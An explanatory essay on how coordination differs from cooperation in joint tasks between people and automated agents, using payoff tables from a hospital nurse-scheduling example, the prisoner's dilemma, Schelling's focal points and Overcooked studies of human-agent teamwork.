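# Cooperation and Coordination Between People and Automation: Conflicting Goals and the Need for Trust

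## Joint tasks and how to read a payoff table

In a joint task, each party's result depends on what the other does. For example, a person might draw up the schedule for one hospital while an automated scheduler does so for a neighbouring one. Both hospitals have rooms to staff and patients waiting, and each can lend the other nurses. A nurse on loan can't treat patients at their own hospital, so a loan that helps one hospital may hurt the other. Automation here means a machine that carries out a function a person used to carry out. Automation that chooses among actions itself, as this scheduler does, is usually called an "agent".

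The hospitals come from a laboratory simulation in Chiou's (2016) doctoral dissertation in industrial engineering, *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*. Chiou built them as a microworld, a simplified simulation that keeps changing while people work in it. The participant sees six hospital rooms, a timer and a control panel, and assigns patients and staff to the rooms. In one version, a request from the other hospital for staff pops up over the control panel. Afterwards, a bar for each hospital shows how many patients it treated and how many of those were due to the participant's contribution. Chiou used this setting to study how people treat an agent that shares readily and one that does not.

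### From supervising a machine to working beside it

Most of the older research on people and automation was about a different arrangement, called supervisory control. A machine runs a process by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it, reprograms it from time to time and steps in when something goes wrong. Chiou takes her definition from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator on a ship might order such an arm to take a nut off a bolt, watch the work on a screen, and take over with a joystick if the arm gets stuck. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) found similar jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit and patient monitoring. In all of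 these jobs, the person can overrule the machine, which has no say in what the person does.

The person, then, can err by stepping in too late or too often. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in charge as it flew them into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. In both, people misjudge how much to leave to the machine, so researchers had reason to measure how much they do leave to it, which is called reliance.

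Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* made the measurement finer for alarms by separating compliance from reliance. Compliance concerns what the operator does when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in this narrower sense, what the operator does while it is silent.

The experiment in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) is typical of the work that followed. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

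The students adjusted sensibly to the aids' errors, but their performance suffered. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid went along with only 35 per cent of its false alarms and still responded to 93 per cent of the true ones. Those with the miss-prone aid caught nearly all the failures it missed, but they also reported a failure in 18 per cent of the trials where it was rightly silent. Dixon and colleagues scored how well each group told failures from normal running, with higher scores being better. The unaided students scored 3.03, the group with the miss-prone aid 2.61 and the group with the false-alarm-prone aid 2.04. The groups were small, and only the last score is reliably worse than the unaided one. Even while their aid was silent, the students with the false-alarm-prone aid also followed the target less well than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept checking the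 gauge for themselves.

In studies like this, the experimenter varies how reliable the machine is and measures how the person responds. This design works well for an alarm, which can be right or wrong but gains nothing when the operator believes it and has no resources of its own to protect. Much of the field also assumed that the machine has nothing at stake. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee observe in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that the outcome of interest under supervisory control is usually signal detection, meaning how well the person and the machine together tell real events from noise. According to *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter in a report by the U.S. National Academies, most of the literature on teams and on trust in automation assumes that the parties share a goal.

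Chiou argues in the dissertation that this picture fit machines less and less. They had begun to perform whole functions, from taking in information to acting on it. Trading algorithms, for instance, deal with human traders who are not in charge of them. She also saw reasons to want more equal roles. In fast and dangerous work, a person who only monitors may have very little time to step in, and long monitoring makes people complacent and lets their skills decay. Someone who takes part throughout avoids these problems, at least partly.

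That last point is open to doubt. Giving a machine equal authority involves giving it more autonomy, and *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) points to evidence that more autonomous machines can leave operators less aware of what is going on and less able to intervene when control returns to them. The paper also reports that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

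Equal roles also do not imply conflicting interests. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, a 2026 survey, describes one class of team in which a person and an AI perform the same role and share the leadership. Its examples are video games. In one, the pair try to score goals in *Rocket League*, where either can take control of the ball. In another, they have eight minutes to collect as many boxes as possible in numerical order. Each goal or box counts for both partners, so neither has much to gain by letting the other down.

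The hospital task differs from that of the student listening to an alarm because each hospital has its own patients. Even when the agent's request for a nurse is accurate and the other hospital really is short of staff, granting it may leave the person's own hospital worse off. The person has to weigh that harm against the benefit to the other hospital, and consider whether the agent will lend a nurse in return when the person's hospital is busy. The person can't judge any of this from a figure for the agent's reliability at scheduling.

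### The payoff table

The person needs a description of the situation. The National Academies chapter uses the term "situation structure" for the choices open to each party, the outcomes of those choices, and the way the outcomes depend on what the other party chooses. When there are two parties with two choices each, all of this fits in a payoff table. The table comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on one another. A payoff is a number that stands for how well a party does. In the hospital example, it is the number of patients treated at the party's own hospital. The automated scheduler's designers built it to raise this number, so calling the number a payoff does not imply that the program wants anything.

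In the simplest case, the hospitals do not affect each other. Suppose for now that nobody can lend nurses and that each hospital has one extra room. A hospital that opens its room treats 4 patients in the next hour, and one that leaves it closed treats 3, whatever its neighbour does. These numbers are made up to illustrate the pattern.

| | Agent opens its room | Agent leaves its room closed |
|---|---|---|
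| **Person opens the room** | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Person leaves the room closed** | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

The person chooses the row and the agent chooses the column. The first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the agent's. So if the person opens the room and the agent does not, they end up in the top right cell, where the person's hospital treats 4 patients and the agent's treats 3.

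A best response is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. The person's best response is the row with the highest first number in a given column. If the agent opens its room, the person gets 4 by opening and 3 by not opening, so opening is the best response. The person's payoffs are the same if the agent leaves its room closed. The agent's best response is the column with the highest second number in a given row, which is also to open in both cases.

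A choice is dominant if it is the best response to everything the other party might do. Opening the room is dominant for both parties here. A party with a dominant choice can decide without predicting what its partner will do, but many situations have no dominant choice.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither party could do better by changing its own choice alone. We can find one by checking each cell. The bottom right cell (3, 3) is not an equilibrium because the person could move up and get 4. At the top right, the agent could move left and get 4 instead of 3, and at the bottom left, the person could gain by moving up. Only the top left cell, with both rooms open, is an equilibrium. It also has the largest total, 8 patients against 7 or 6 elsewhere. The definition doesn't guarantee this, and in some tables both parties would be better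 off in a cell other than the equilibrium.

There is nothing to coordinate in this table, because Chiou defines coordination as the management of dependencies and the table has none. The person would have no use for knowing the agent's plans, and a promise from either side would be useless to the other. By the definition of a joint task, the two hospitals still have two separate tasks, even though they appear in the same table.

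*Entry #1* of *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* (Kelley, Holmes and colleagues, 2003) calls this situation independence. Its example is two students who share a flat and withdraw to separate rooms, where each can do as he or she likes without affecting the other. Each person's outcomes are then under "actor control", meaning they depend only on that person's own actions. The book also describes partner control, in which a party's outcome depends on what the other does, and joint control, in which it depends on the combination of the two choices. Every possible table with two parties and two choices each is some mixture of these three components.

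A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Let x be +1 if the person opens the room and −1 if not, and let y be +1 or −1 for the agent's choice in the same way. Any four payoffs for the person can then be written as

payoff = B + Ox + Py + Jxy

where B is the average of the four, O is the effect of the person's own choice, P the effect of the partner's choice, and J the effect of the combination. In the table above B is 3.5. The top row averages 4 and the bottom row 3, and O is half the difference, 0.5. The two columns both average 3.5 for the person, so P is 0, and so is J. Opening the room gives 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, as it should.

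Now suppose the agent can lend a nurse, with y = +1 for lending and −1 for refusing, and that the loan brings the person's hospital two more patients whether or not the extra room is open. P goes from 0 to 1. The person's result now depends heavily on the agent, but the person's best response has not changed. The gain from opening the room is the payoff at x = +1 minus the payoff at x = −1, which is 2O + 2Jy and does not include P. A forecast of the partner's behaviour can change the decision only when J is not zero, because only then does the gain from a choice vary with what the partner does.

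Chiou concedes that the roles of people and machines are seldom as clear-cut as they are in a payoff table, and that one decision often contains many smaller ones. A scheduler with six rooms and a running clock makes many choices in a row, and the value of a nurse changes from one minute to the next. The table omits these details to show whether and how one party's choice affects the other.

Chiou's dissertation builds on earlier work about cooperation between people and machines in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. To separate cooperation from coordination, she compares two payoff tables, one in which both agents want the same combinations of choices and one in which their goals can conflict. She adapted both from *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations*, which draws on social psychology and game theory. Once the hospitals can lend each other nurses, the question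 is what changes when one party could gain by letting the other down.

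## Coordination: acting together when interests agree

Two parties can depend on each other even when neither would gain by letting the other down. Suppose the two hospitals have agreed to swap a pair of nurses with different skills and have only the handover time left to settle. Both want the swap and neither minds when it happens, but the swap will fail unless both schedulers pick the same time.

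This is a problem of coordination, which Chiou defines as the management of dependencies, following Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994). Malone and Crowston noticed that a few kinds of dependency recur in factories, offices and computers, and argued that a remedy from one field could work in another. The table lists four of these dependencies and their remedies, illustrated with hospital examples.

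| Dependency | Example from the hospitals | Ways to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Both hospitals need the same spare nurse | First come, first served; a priority order; a budget; a manager's decision; bidding |
| Ordering | Staff must clean a room before the next patient enters | Notification; sequencing; tracking |
| Usability | One scheduler has to read the other's staff list | Standards; asking users what they need; designing with them |
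| Simultaneity | Two nurses must change places at the same time | Scheduling; synchronisation |

There may be several ways to manage the same dependency. If three people in a workshop need the same machine, they can queue for it, keep to fixed time slots, ask a manager to decide, or bid against each other. When one task must follow another, a notification may be enough. For example, when a car designer's finished drawing arrives in an engineer's in-box, the engineer knows that work on manufacturing the part can begin.

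Malone and Crowston define coordination broadly enough to include cases where the parties' interests conflict, and they treat even competition as one way of managing dependencies. So we can't tell from the kind of dependency whether anyone is tempted to let a partner down. Two hospitals that both need the same spare nurse can manage that shared resource by "first come, first served", but the hospital that comes second still loses out. To see whether interests conflict, we need to know the payoffs. In a pure coordination problem, both parties rank the outcomes the same way.

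### The handover table

Suppose the nurses can change over at 2 or 3 o'clock. If the schedulers pick the same time, each hospital can treat 5 extra patients. If they pick different times, the swap fails and neither hospital can treat any extra patients.

| | Agent picks 2 o'clock | Agent picks 3 o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| **Person picks 2 o'clock** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Person picks 3 o'clock** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

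Neither party has a dominant choice, because each does best by choosing the same time as the other, whether that is 2 o'clock or 3 o'clock. Both cells with matching times are equilibria. Neither party is tempted to gain at the other's expense, because the two payoffs in each cell are equal and a party can't hurt its partner without hurting itself just as much.

Coordination is difficult here because there are two equilibria with equal payoffs. Let p be the person's estimate of the probability that the agent picks 2 o'clock. On average, the person then gets 5p by picking 2 o'clock and 5(1 − p) by picking 3 o'clock. If p is one half, both choices give 2.5 and thinking harder will not help. Two schedulers who each choose at random also average 2.5, because they match half the time. They do worse when there are more times to choose from. With twelve possible hours, they would match one time in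 twelve and average about 0.4.

One message solves the problem, as long as the receiver believes it. If the agent announces 2 o'clock and the person acts on that, both get 5. The person has good reason to believe the message. Once the person has chosen 2 o'clock, the agent gets 5 by keeping to that time and 0 by switching, and it gains nothing by announcing a time it doesn't plan to use. The announcement therefore holds without a contract or penalty.

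The message has to arrive. If one message in ten gets lost and the person then has to guess, the average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2.5, or 4.75. Two messages can also be worse than one. If the person proposes 2 o'clock just as the agent proposes 3 o'clock, and each gives way to the other, they miss each other again, so they need a rule about whose message counts.

### Coordinating without a message

People can often coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. Schelling told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine Region Focus (2005) that he wanted to find out whether people could coordinate with no communication at all. In *The Strategy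 of Conflict* (1960), he called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out as the natural one even though the parties have arranged nothing.

Schelling also asked 42 people to play a game with the same structure as the handover table, in which two players each pick heads or tails and win if they pick the same. Of the 42, 36 picked heads. Two people drawn at random from a group like that would match about 76 per cent of the time. With the payoffs of the handover table, they would average about 3.8, compared with 2.5 from guessing and 5 from a believed message.

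The payoffs don't favor heads over tails. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* attributes the players' success to shared frames of reference, such as social conventions and norms. It describes another game in which two people each name a positive whole number and win if the numbers match. Both typically name 1, even though there are infinitely many choices.

For a focal point to work, both parties have to notice the same thing, and each has to expect the other to notice it and act on it. A person and a machine may choose differently. Suppose the possible handover times are 11.40, noon and 12.20. Most people would probably choose noon, but a scheduling program that breaks ties by taking the earliest free slot will always choose 11.40. The rule is sensible, and a second copy of the program would make the same choice, but a person who doesn't know the rule and chooses noon will miss the handover.

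A convention is a standing solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, handovers might always happen on the hour. Once both parties expect the convention to be followed, neither gains by departing from it. A signal can coordinate them on a single occasion, provided that both can see it and each knows that the other can see it.

Conventions and signals both depend on the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that support interdependent action, which the National Academies chapter, following Klein and colleagues (2005), calls common ground. Two nurses who trained in the same hospital already share much of it. A person and a newly installed scheduler may have almost none, so somebody has to supply it, perhaps by teaching the person the program's rule or by building the person's habits into the program.

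### Failure without a conflict of goals

Coordination can therefore fail even when everybody wants the same thing. Malone and Crowston's examples include passengers who sit on an airport runway because the airline cannot find a gate for their plane, and a word processor that stops working in a new version of the operating system. In another of their examples, two computer processes each add a deposit to the same bank account. If the balance is 100, both processes may read 100 before either stores a new balance. One then adds 20 and stores 120, and the other adds 30 and stores 130. The balance should be 150, but the first deposit is lost. Programmers prevent this by stopping the processes from updating the balance at the same time.

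The parties can also match and still do badly. Suppose a 3 o'clock handover brings each hospital only 3 extra patients, while one at 2 o'clock still brings 5. Both hospitals prefer 2 o'clock, but if they usually meet at 3, neither can do better alone, because a scheduler that switches to 2 by itself gets 0. A program that learns by trial and error can also get stuck at 3 if its partner happens not to choose 2 whenever it does.

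### A shared score in Overcooked

In the video game *Overcooked*, two cooks make onion soup against the clock. Researchers use a simplified version to test how well artificial agents work with people. A player has to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and deliver it. Both players receive the same reward for each delivery, so their interests agree completely. In *Who is Helping Whom*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) asked whether a high score shows that the two players are working together. They call working together "cooperation", but they studied coordination, because neither player can gain at the other's expense.

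They compared two kitchens. In one, the layout restricts movement so that neither player can make soup without the other. They call this required cooperation, a term from Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016). In the other, cooperation is non-required because each player can reach everything and do the whole job alone. Players can still save walking by passing onions across a counter in the middle.

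Biswas and colleagues counted how often the players built on each other's work by describing each action in terms of the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true. For example, picking up an onion from the counter requires an onion to be there, and putting one there meets that requirement. When one player's action makes true a fact that the other's action requires, the pair of actions is an interdependence. It is constructive if the object contributes to a delivered soup and wasn't merely passed back and forth between the players. If a player leaves an onion on the counter and the partner never picks it up, this is not counted as an interdependence but is recorded as an attempt that the partner did not take up.

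The researchers tested four agents, named FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE after the methods that produced them. Each method aims to produce an agent that can work with someone it has never met. All four agents learned the game by playing with a varied population of simulated partners, and were rewarded for the team's score. The methods differ mainly in how they vary the partners. Thirty-one students played with the agents in the final study, after a pilot with five others. The table gives the averages and lists constructive interdependencies as "useful passes".

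| Agent | Score, non-required | Useful passes | Attempts not taken up | Score, required | Useful passes | Attempts not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Teams with COLE scored higher in the non-required kitchen than in the required one, while making about a sixth as many useful passes. Across the teams with people, the correlation between score and useful passes was 0.81 in the required kitchen and 0.19 in the non-required one. The high correlation in the required kitchen is not very surprising, since players there cannot deliver a soup without passing something. In the non-required kitchen, the score is a poor measure of how much the players used each other's work. When the agents played with copies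 of themselves in that kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE made 10.2 useful passes and HSP made 1.8.

A good team score can hide a weak partner because the reward is shared and a person can make up for what the agent fails to do. If a student delivers four soups and the agent delivers none, the team gets the same score as if each had delivered two.

However, poor coordination did lower the score when Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to use. HSP and FCP took up none of the partner's attempts, and their teams scored 0. COLE took up about one attempt in nine, and its team scored 36, with 0.6 useful passes where a fully adapted partner would have reached 4.4. A person might have made up for this by cooking alone when the agent ignored them, but the scripted partner did not.

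Two players who cook at separate ends of the kitchen and keep out of each other's way may be coordinating well, but they make no passes, so counting passes can't distinguish them from a busy player paired with an idle one. To find out who contributes little, an experimenter would also have to count what each player does, or compare the team's score with what the person achieves alone.

The students rated their partners better than the counts suggest. In an appendix to the 2025 version of *Who is Helping Whom*, Biswas and colleagues report that students in the non-required kitchen gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that the partner responded to their attempts to work together, and 3.31 to the statement that it tried to work with them. Both averages are slightly but reliably above the neutral 3. The researchers take this as evidence that impressions are a poor guide to what a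 team does. It could equally mean that the students' idea of working together includes things the measure leaves out.

The agents' habits probably come from their training. When several ways of playing earn a reward, an agent may settle on working alone before it has tried passing often enough to learn its benefits. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for useful passes to the training reward of FCP, MEP and HSP. The agents learned to pass more, but the task score stayed about the same, so the extra passes may not have been worth making in that kitchen. They might still help a new human partner who relies on passing, but the training curves can't measure that.

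### What trust does here

The handover table still leaves the person with the risk that the agent will announce 2 o'clock and then fail to have its nurse ready. If the agent does what it announced with probability r, a person who follows the announcement gets 5r on average. That is 4.5 when r is 0.9 but only 2.5 when r is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. So the person needs some confidence that the agent is competent enough to carry out its part.

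Predictability matters even more than competence. An agent with a wrong clock might announce 2 o'clock but turn up at 3 nine times out of ten. A person who knows this can choose 3 o'clock and get an average payoff of 4.5, the same as with an agent that is right nine times out of ten.

The person does not need to worry about the agent's motives, because an agent that let the person down would lose the same 5 patients. Pure coordination therefore does not require confidence in the other party's motives, which is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by trust.

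Erin Chiou and John Lee argued in 2021 that trust plays a part in both coordination and cooperation but has different benefits in each. According to the National Academies chapter, they see the benefits in coordination as mostly interpersonal. People who find each other good to work with build goodwill, which helps them later. In cooperation, trust directly affects the result of the decision at hand.

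Whether the handover table supports this depends on how broadly trust is defined. Believing the agent's message raises the person's average from 2.5 to 5 straight away, so if trust includes confidence that the agent will do what it announced, it affects the immediate result here too. Chiou and Lee's claim is more convincing where both parties already know what to do from a timetable or convention. The handover then succeeds whether or not the person thinks well of the agent, and any benefit of that good opinion comes later, perhaps when the timetable breaks down and the two have to improvise.

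The *Overcooked* results suggest how such goodwill might end. A player who keeps putting onions on the counter for a partner that ignores them has good reason to stop, and then the pair can't benefit from passing even if the partner improves. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research in which unreturned help damaged trust, though they did not measure trust themselves. In *Overcooked*, the player only has to judge whether the partner will pick up the onion, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the player would also have to consider whether the partner does better by leaving it there.

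## Cooperation: acting together when each side could gain by defecting

Suppose each hospital has a nurse with a skill the other lacks, and both schedulers must decide at the start of a shift whether to lend that nurse out. If both share, each hospital has a complete team and treats 5 patients. If both keep their nurses, each treats 3. If only one shares, it has too few staff to open its rooms and treats nobody, while the other has both nurses and treats 6. The schedulers decide at the same time, and neither can change its decision afterwards.

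| | Agent shares | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Person shares** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Person keeps** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the agent shares, the person's hospital treats 6 patients by keeping and 5 by sharing. If the agent keeps, the person's hospital treats 3 by keeping and 0 by sharing. Keeping is dominant for the person because it is the best response to either choice, and the same is true for the agent. Defecting means choosing the action that serves oneself at the partner's expense, which here is keeping the nurse.

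The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both keep. If both share, either party could get 6 by switching to keep. If only one shares, that party could switch and get 3 instead of 0. So when each scheduler does the best it can for its own hospital, the two hospitals treat 6 patients in total, when they could have treated 10. A one-sided loan also gives a total of 6, so the total rises only if both share.

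One believed message was enough in the handover problem, but here the person does better by keeping even if they believe the agent's announcement that it will share. They also have little reason to believe it. An agent that plans to keep its nurse gets 6 if the person shares and 3 if not, so it has a good reason to promise a loan it won't make.

The formula from the first payoff table shows how the two hospitals' interests conflict. With x = +1 for sharing and −1 for keeping, the person's payoffs give B = 3.5, O = −1, P = 2 and J = 0.5. Sharing lowers a party's own payoff, while its partner's sharing raises it by more on average. The gain from sharing, 2O + 2Jy, is −1 if the partner shares and −3 if the partner keeps, so a party always loses by sharing, whatever its partner does.

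### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later explained the idea to psychologists at Stanford by making up a story in which two prisoners can each confess or stay silent. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent.

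The four payoffs have names, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. Each party gets the reward if both cooperate and the punishment if both defect. A party that defects alone gets the temptation, and one that cooperates alone gets the sucker's payoff. A table is a prisoner's dilemma if

temptation > reward > punishment > sucker's payoff.

For the nurses, this is 6 > 5 > 3 > 0. Defecting is dominant because the temptation exceeds the reward and the punishment exceeds the sucker's payoff. Both parties do worse by defecting together than by cooperating because the reward exceeds the punishment. These results depend only on the order of the payoffs. Comparing the totals of 10 and 6 also requires payoffs that can be added together, as counts of patients can. For repeated play, theorists usually also require twice the reward to exceed the temptation plus the sucker's payoff, so that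 a pair can't do better by taking turns to defect.

### Is cooperation a kind of coordination?

Chiou defines cooperation as compromising individual goals and self-interest to achieve shared goals and the collective interest. Two schedulers that share their nurses fit this definition. Each gives up the chance to treat a sixth patient by keeping its nurses while the other shares. Together they treat ten patients, and each does better than if both had kept their nurses.

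Chiou then proposes that cooperation is a sub-class of coordination that involves dependencies between goals. The parties still have to combine their actions in the right way, but if their individual goals differ from the joint goal, they also have to align those goals.

This describes many real loans well. Two hospitals may both be willing to lend a nurse and still fail because one sends its nurse at 2 o'clock and the other expects the swap at 3. In that case, the top left cell of the nurse-sharing table contains a handover table. The National Academies chapter instead treats coordination and cooperation as parallel problems. Coordination concerns the timing or arrangement of joint decisions, and cooperation concerns negotiating and aligning individual goals that differ from the joint one. Hospitals can then succeed at either and fail at the other.

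But cooperation doesn't always involve a matching problem. *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation is 3, the reward 2, the punishment 1 and the sucker's payoff 0. Cooperating always costs a party 1 and brings its partner 2, whatever the partner does, so J in the formula is zero. There is only one equilibrium, so the parties don't have to settle on one of several. A party willing to give up 1 so that its partner gets 2 can do so.

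Whether cooperation is a sub-class of coordination therefore depends on the meaning of "coordination". If it means matching actions, as in the handover table, Yamagishi's game is a counterexample. Chiou uses Malone and Crowston's broader meaning, the management of dependencies. Under that meaning the claim holds, because each party's result in Yamagishi's game depends on the other's choice. But every joint task contains a dependency by definition, so the claim is true of cooperation in any joint task and is not very informative. The informative part of Chiou's proposal is about goals, because conflict between goals distinguishes the nurse-sharing table from the handover table.

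Other researchers relate the two terms differently. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) describes a taxonomy by Huhns and Stephens, who study systems made of many software agents. Huhns and Stephens also treat cooperation as a form of coordination, but only among agents that are not antagonists. They call coordination among competitive or self-interested agents "negotiation". In this scheme, the handover would be cooperation and lending nurses would probably be negotiation, which is nearly the reverse of Chiou's usage. Nandi and Eliott also cite a study of 60 societies by Curry and colleagues, who instead treat coordination as a form of cooperation, listing coordination to mutual advantage as one of seven kinds.

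### Four other definitions

Chiou considered several other definitions before settling on her own. Hoc (2001) defines agents as cooperating when each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and each tries to manage that interference to make the individual activities, and any common task, easier. *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, which draws on work in air traffic control, gives nearly the same definition and credits it to psychologists.

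Chiou objects that Hoc's definition of cooperation doesn't explicitly include goals. This seems inconsistent with her own summary of his criteria, which begins with each agent striving toward goals. A better objection is that Hoc's definition doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

Salas and colleagues, who study human teams, define cooperation as a desire to coordinate by anticipating one another's needs. Chiou finds cooperation, defined this way, hard to separate from motivation and coordination. She also points out that behaviour people associate with cooperation doesn't always produce a good result for the whole system. The definition is also hard to apply when one party is a scheduling program, because a payoff table doesn't show whether a party desires to coordinate.

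Chiou adapts from Dugatkin and colleagues (1992) the idea that cooperation is easiest to identify in actions that benefit a group but leave the individual worse off. Yamagishi and colleagues define cooperation more exactly, as raising someone else's welfare at an opportunity cost smaller than the benefit. An act is not genuine cooperation if the person could not have gained by defecting. In one of their examples, a theatregoer asks a stranger to watch a coat, and the stranger cooperates by passing up the chance to steal it.

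The next table applies all five definitions to the handover and to the loan of nurses. The last column covers a scheduler that shares its nurses while its partner keeps its own.

| Definition | Both pick 2 o'clock | Both share nurses | One shares, the other keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiou: compromising individual goals for shared ones | No, the goals don't conflict | Yes | Yes for the sharer, if it was pursuing a shared goal |
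| Hoc: managing interference | Yes, if they noticed the possible clash and settled it | Yes, if they worked it out together | Depends on how they reached their decisions |
| Salas: desire to coordinate | Yes, if they wanted to match | Yes, if they acted on each other's needs | Depends on what the sharer wanted |
| Dugatkin: individual cost, group benefit | No, there is no cost | Yes, each gives up 1 and the total is 10 | No, the total is still 6 |
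| Yamagishi and colleagues: benefit to the other exceeds own cost | No, there is no cost | Yes, each gives up 1 and the other gains 5 | No, the sharer gives up 3 and the other gains 3 |

Hoc's and Salas's definitions depend on how the parties reached their choices, which the payoffs don't show. A scheduler could study its neighbour's needs, predict them correctly and still keep its nurse.

The last column is a problem for the definitions based on costs and benefits. A scheduler that lends its nurse and gets nothing back seems, if anything, more cooperative than one whose partner returns the favour. Yet under a strict reading of those definitions, the loan isn't cooperation, because it only moves three patients' worth of treatment from one hospital to the other. It would also be odd if a scheduler couldn't know whether it was cooperating until it saw what its partner had done.

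We can repair the definition by judging the act on its expected results at the time of the decision. Let q be the probability that the partner shares. On average, sharing then costs the scheduler 1 × q + 3 × (1 − q), or 3 − 2q, and brings the partner 5 × q + 3 × (1 − q), or 3 + 2q. The benefit exceeds the cost whenever q is above zero, so sharing counts as cooperation unless the scheduler is certain that its partner will keep. This also repairs Dugatkin's version, since sharing raises the expected total by 4q.

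Wu, Paeng and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making*, adopted Yamagishi's definition for a game in which two players entrust coins to each other, and each then keeps or returns the coins it receives. Returned coins double, so a player who returns 5 coins gives up 5 and the partner gets 10, whatever the partner does with the coins it holds. The experimenters can count how often players return coins without having to determine what a person or a robot wanted.

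Yamagishi's definition also covers cases that Chiou's leaves out, because Chiou's requires a shared goal. The stranger in the theatre has no obvious goal in common with the owner of the coat. The nurse-sharing table doesn't contain a shared goal, since neither party's payoff includes the total of 10. A shared goal of treating as many patients as possible at both hospitals would have to come from somewhere else, such as a health authority responsible for both or a scheduler who cares about the neighbour's patients.

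Philosophers have a related dispute about whether people need shared intentions to cooperate. *Cooperation* argues that they do not, and that some coordinated activities are not cooperative, whether or not they come from shared intentions. If cooperation does not require shared intentions, a person and a program could cooperate without anyone first establishing that the program has intentions.

### What "cooperative" means in other fields

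Researchers in multi-agent learning, who train several programs to act in the same environment, often call a task "fully cooperative" when all the agents receive the same payoff. Nandi and Eliott cite Boutilier (1999) as saying that agents in such a system have no reason to deliberate strategically. The handover table and *Overcooked* are fully cooperative in this sense, but the nurse-sharing table is not. Tan (1993) used "cooperative" in another sense, for agents that share information, records of their experience or the policies they have learned.

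This can mislead someone choosing a program for the hospitals, because a program may have an excellent record on fully cooperative tasks without ever having had the chance to gain by defecting. Such a record shows that the program can match its actions to a partner's, but not whether it would lend a nurse. A designer might retrain the program on single rounds of the nurse-sharing table with changing partners, and reward it only for patients at its own hospital. If it learned well, it would learn to keep its nurse, because keeping earns more reward whatever the partner does.

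The other confusing phrase is "cooperative game theory", the study of which groups will form and how their members will divide the gains when players can make binding agreements. In non-cooperative game theory, an agreement holds only if each player finds it worth keeping. The term "non-cooperative" does not imply that the players behave badly. Both the nurse-sharing table and the handover table are non-cooperative games because the players cannot make binding agreements, even though nobody has a reason to defect over the handover.

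A binding agreement can even remove the need for cooperation in Yamagishi's sense. Suppose the hospitals sign a contract to share, and each would consider the fine for breaking it as bad as losing 4 patients. Keeping is then worth 2 if the partner shares and −1 if the partner keeps, compared with 5 and 0 for sharing. Sharing is now dominant, so neither hospital gives anything up by sharing.

### Words that shift between design and evaluation

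Nandi and Eliott argue that such differences in vocabulary can cause harm. They think observers of multi-agent systems tend to mistake coordination for cooperation, and then cooperation for moral alignment, because people see cooperation as good. A system that merely maximises a shared score may then seem trustworthy because its designers called it cooperative. Two experts may watch the same agents and classify them differently, which Nandi and Eliott compare to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck.

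The argument is plausible, and Nandi and Eliott cite experiments by Langer and colleagues in which the term used for an algorithmic system affected how people judged it. However, Nandi and Eliott's own paper is conceptual. They don't describe a deployed system that failed because its designers confused the two words, or test whether calling a system "cooperative" makes people trust it more.

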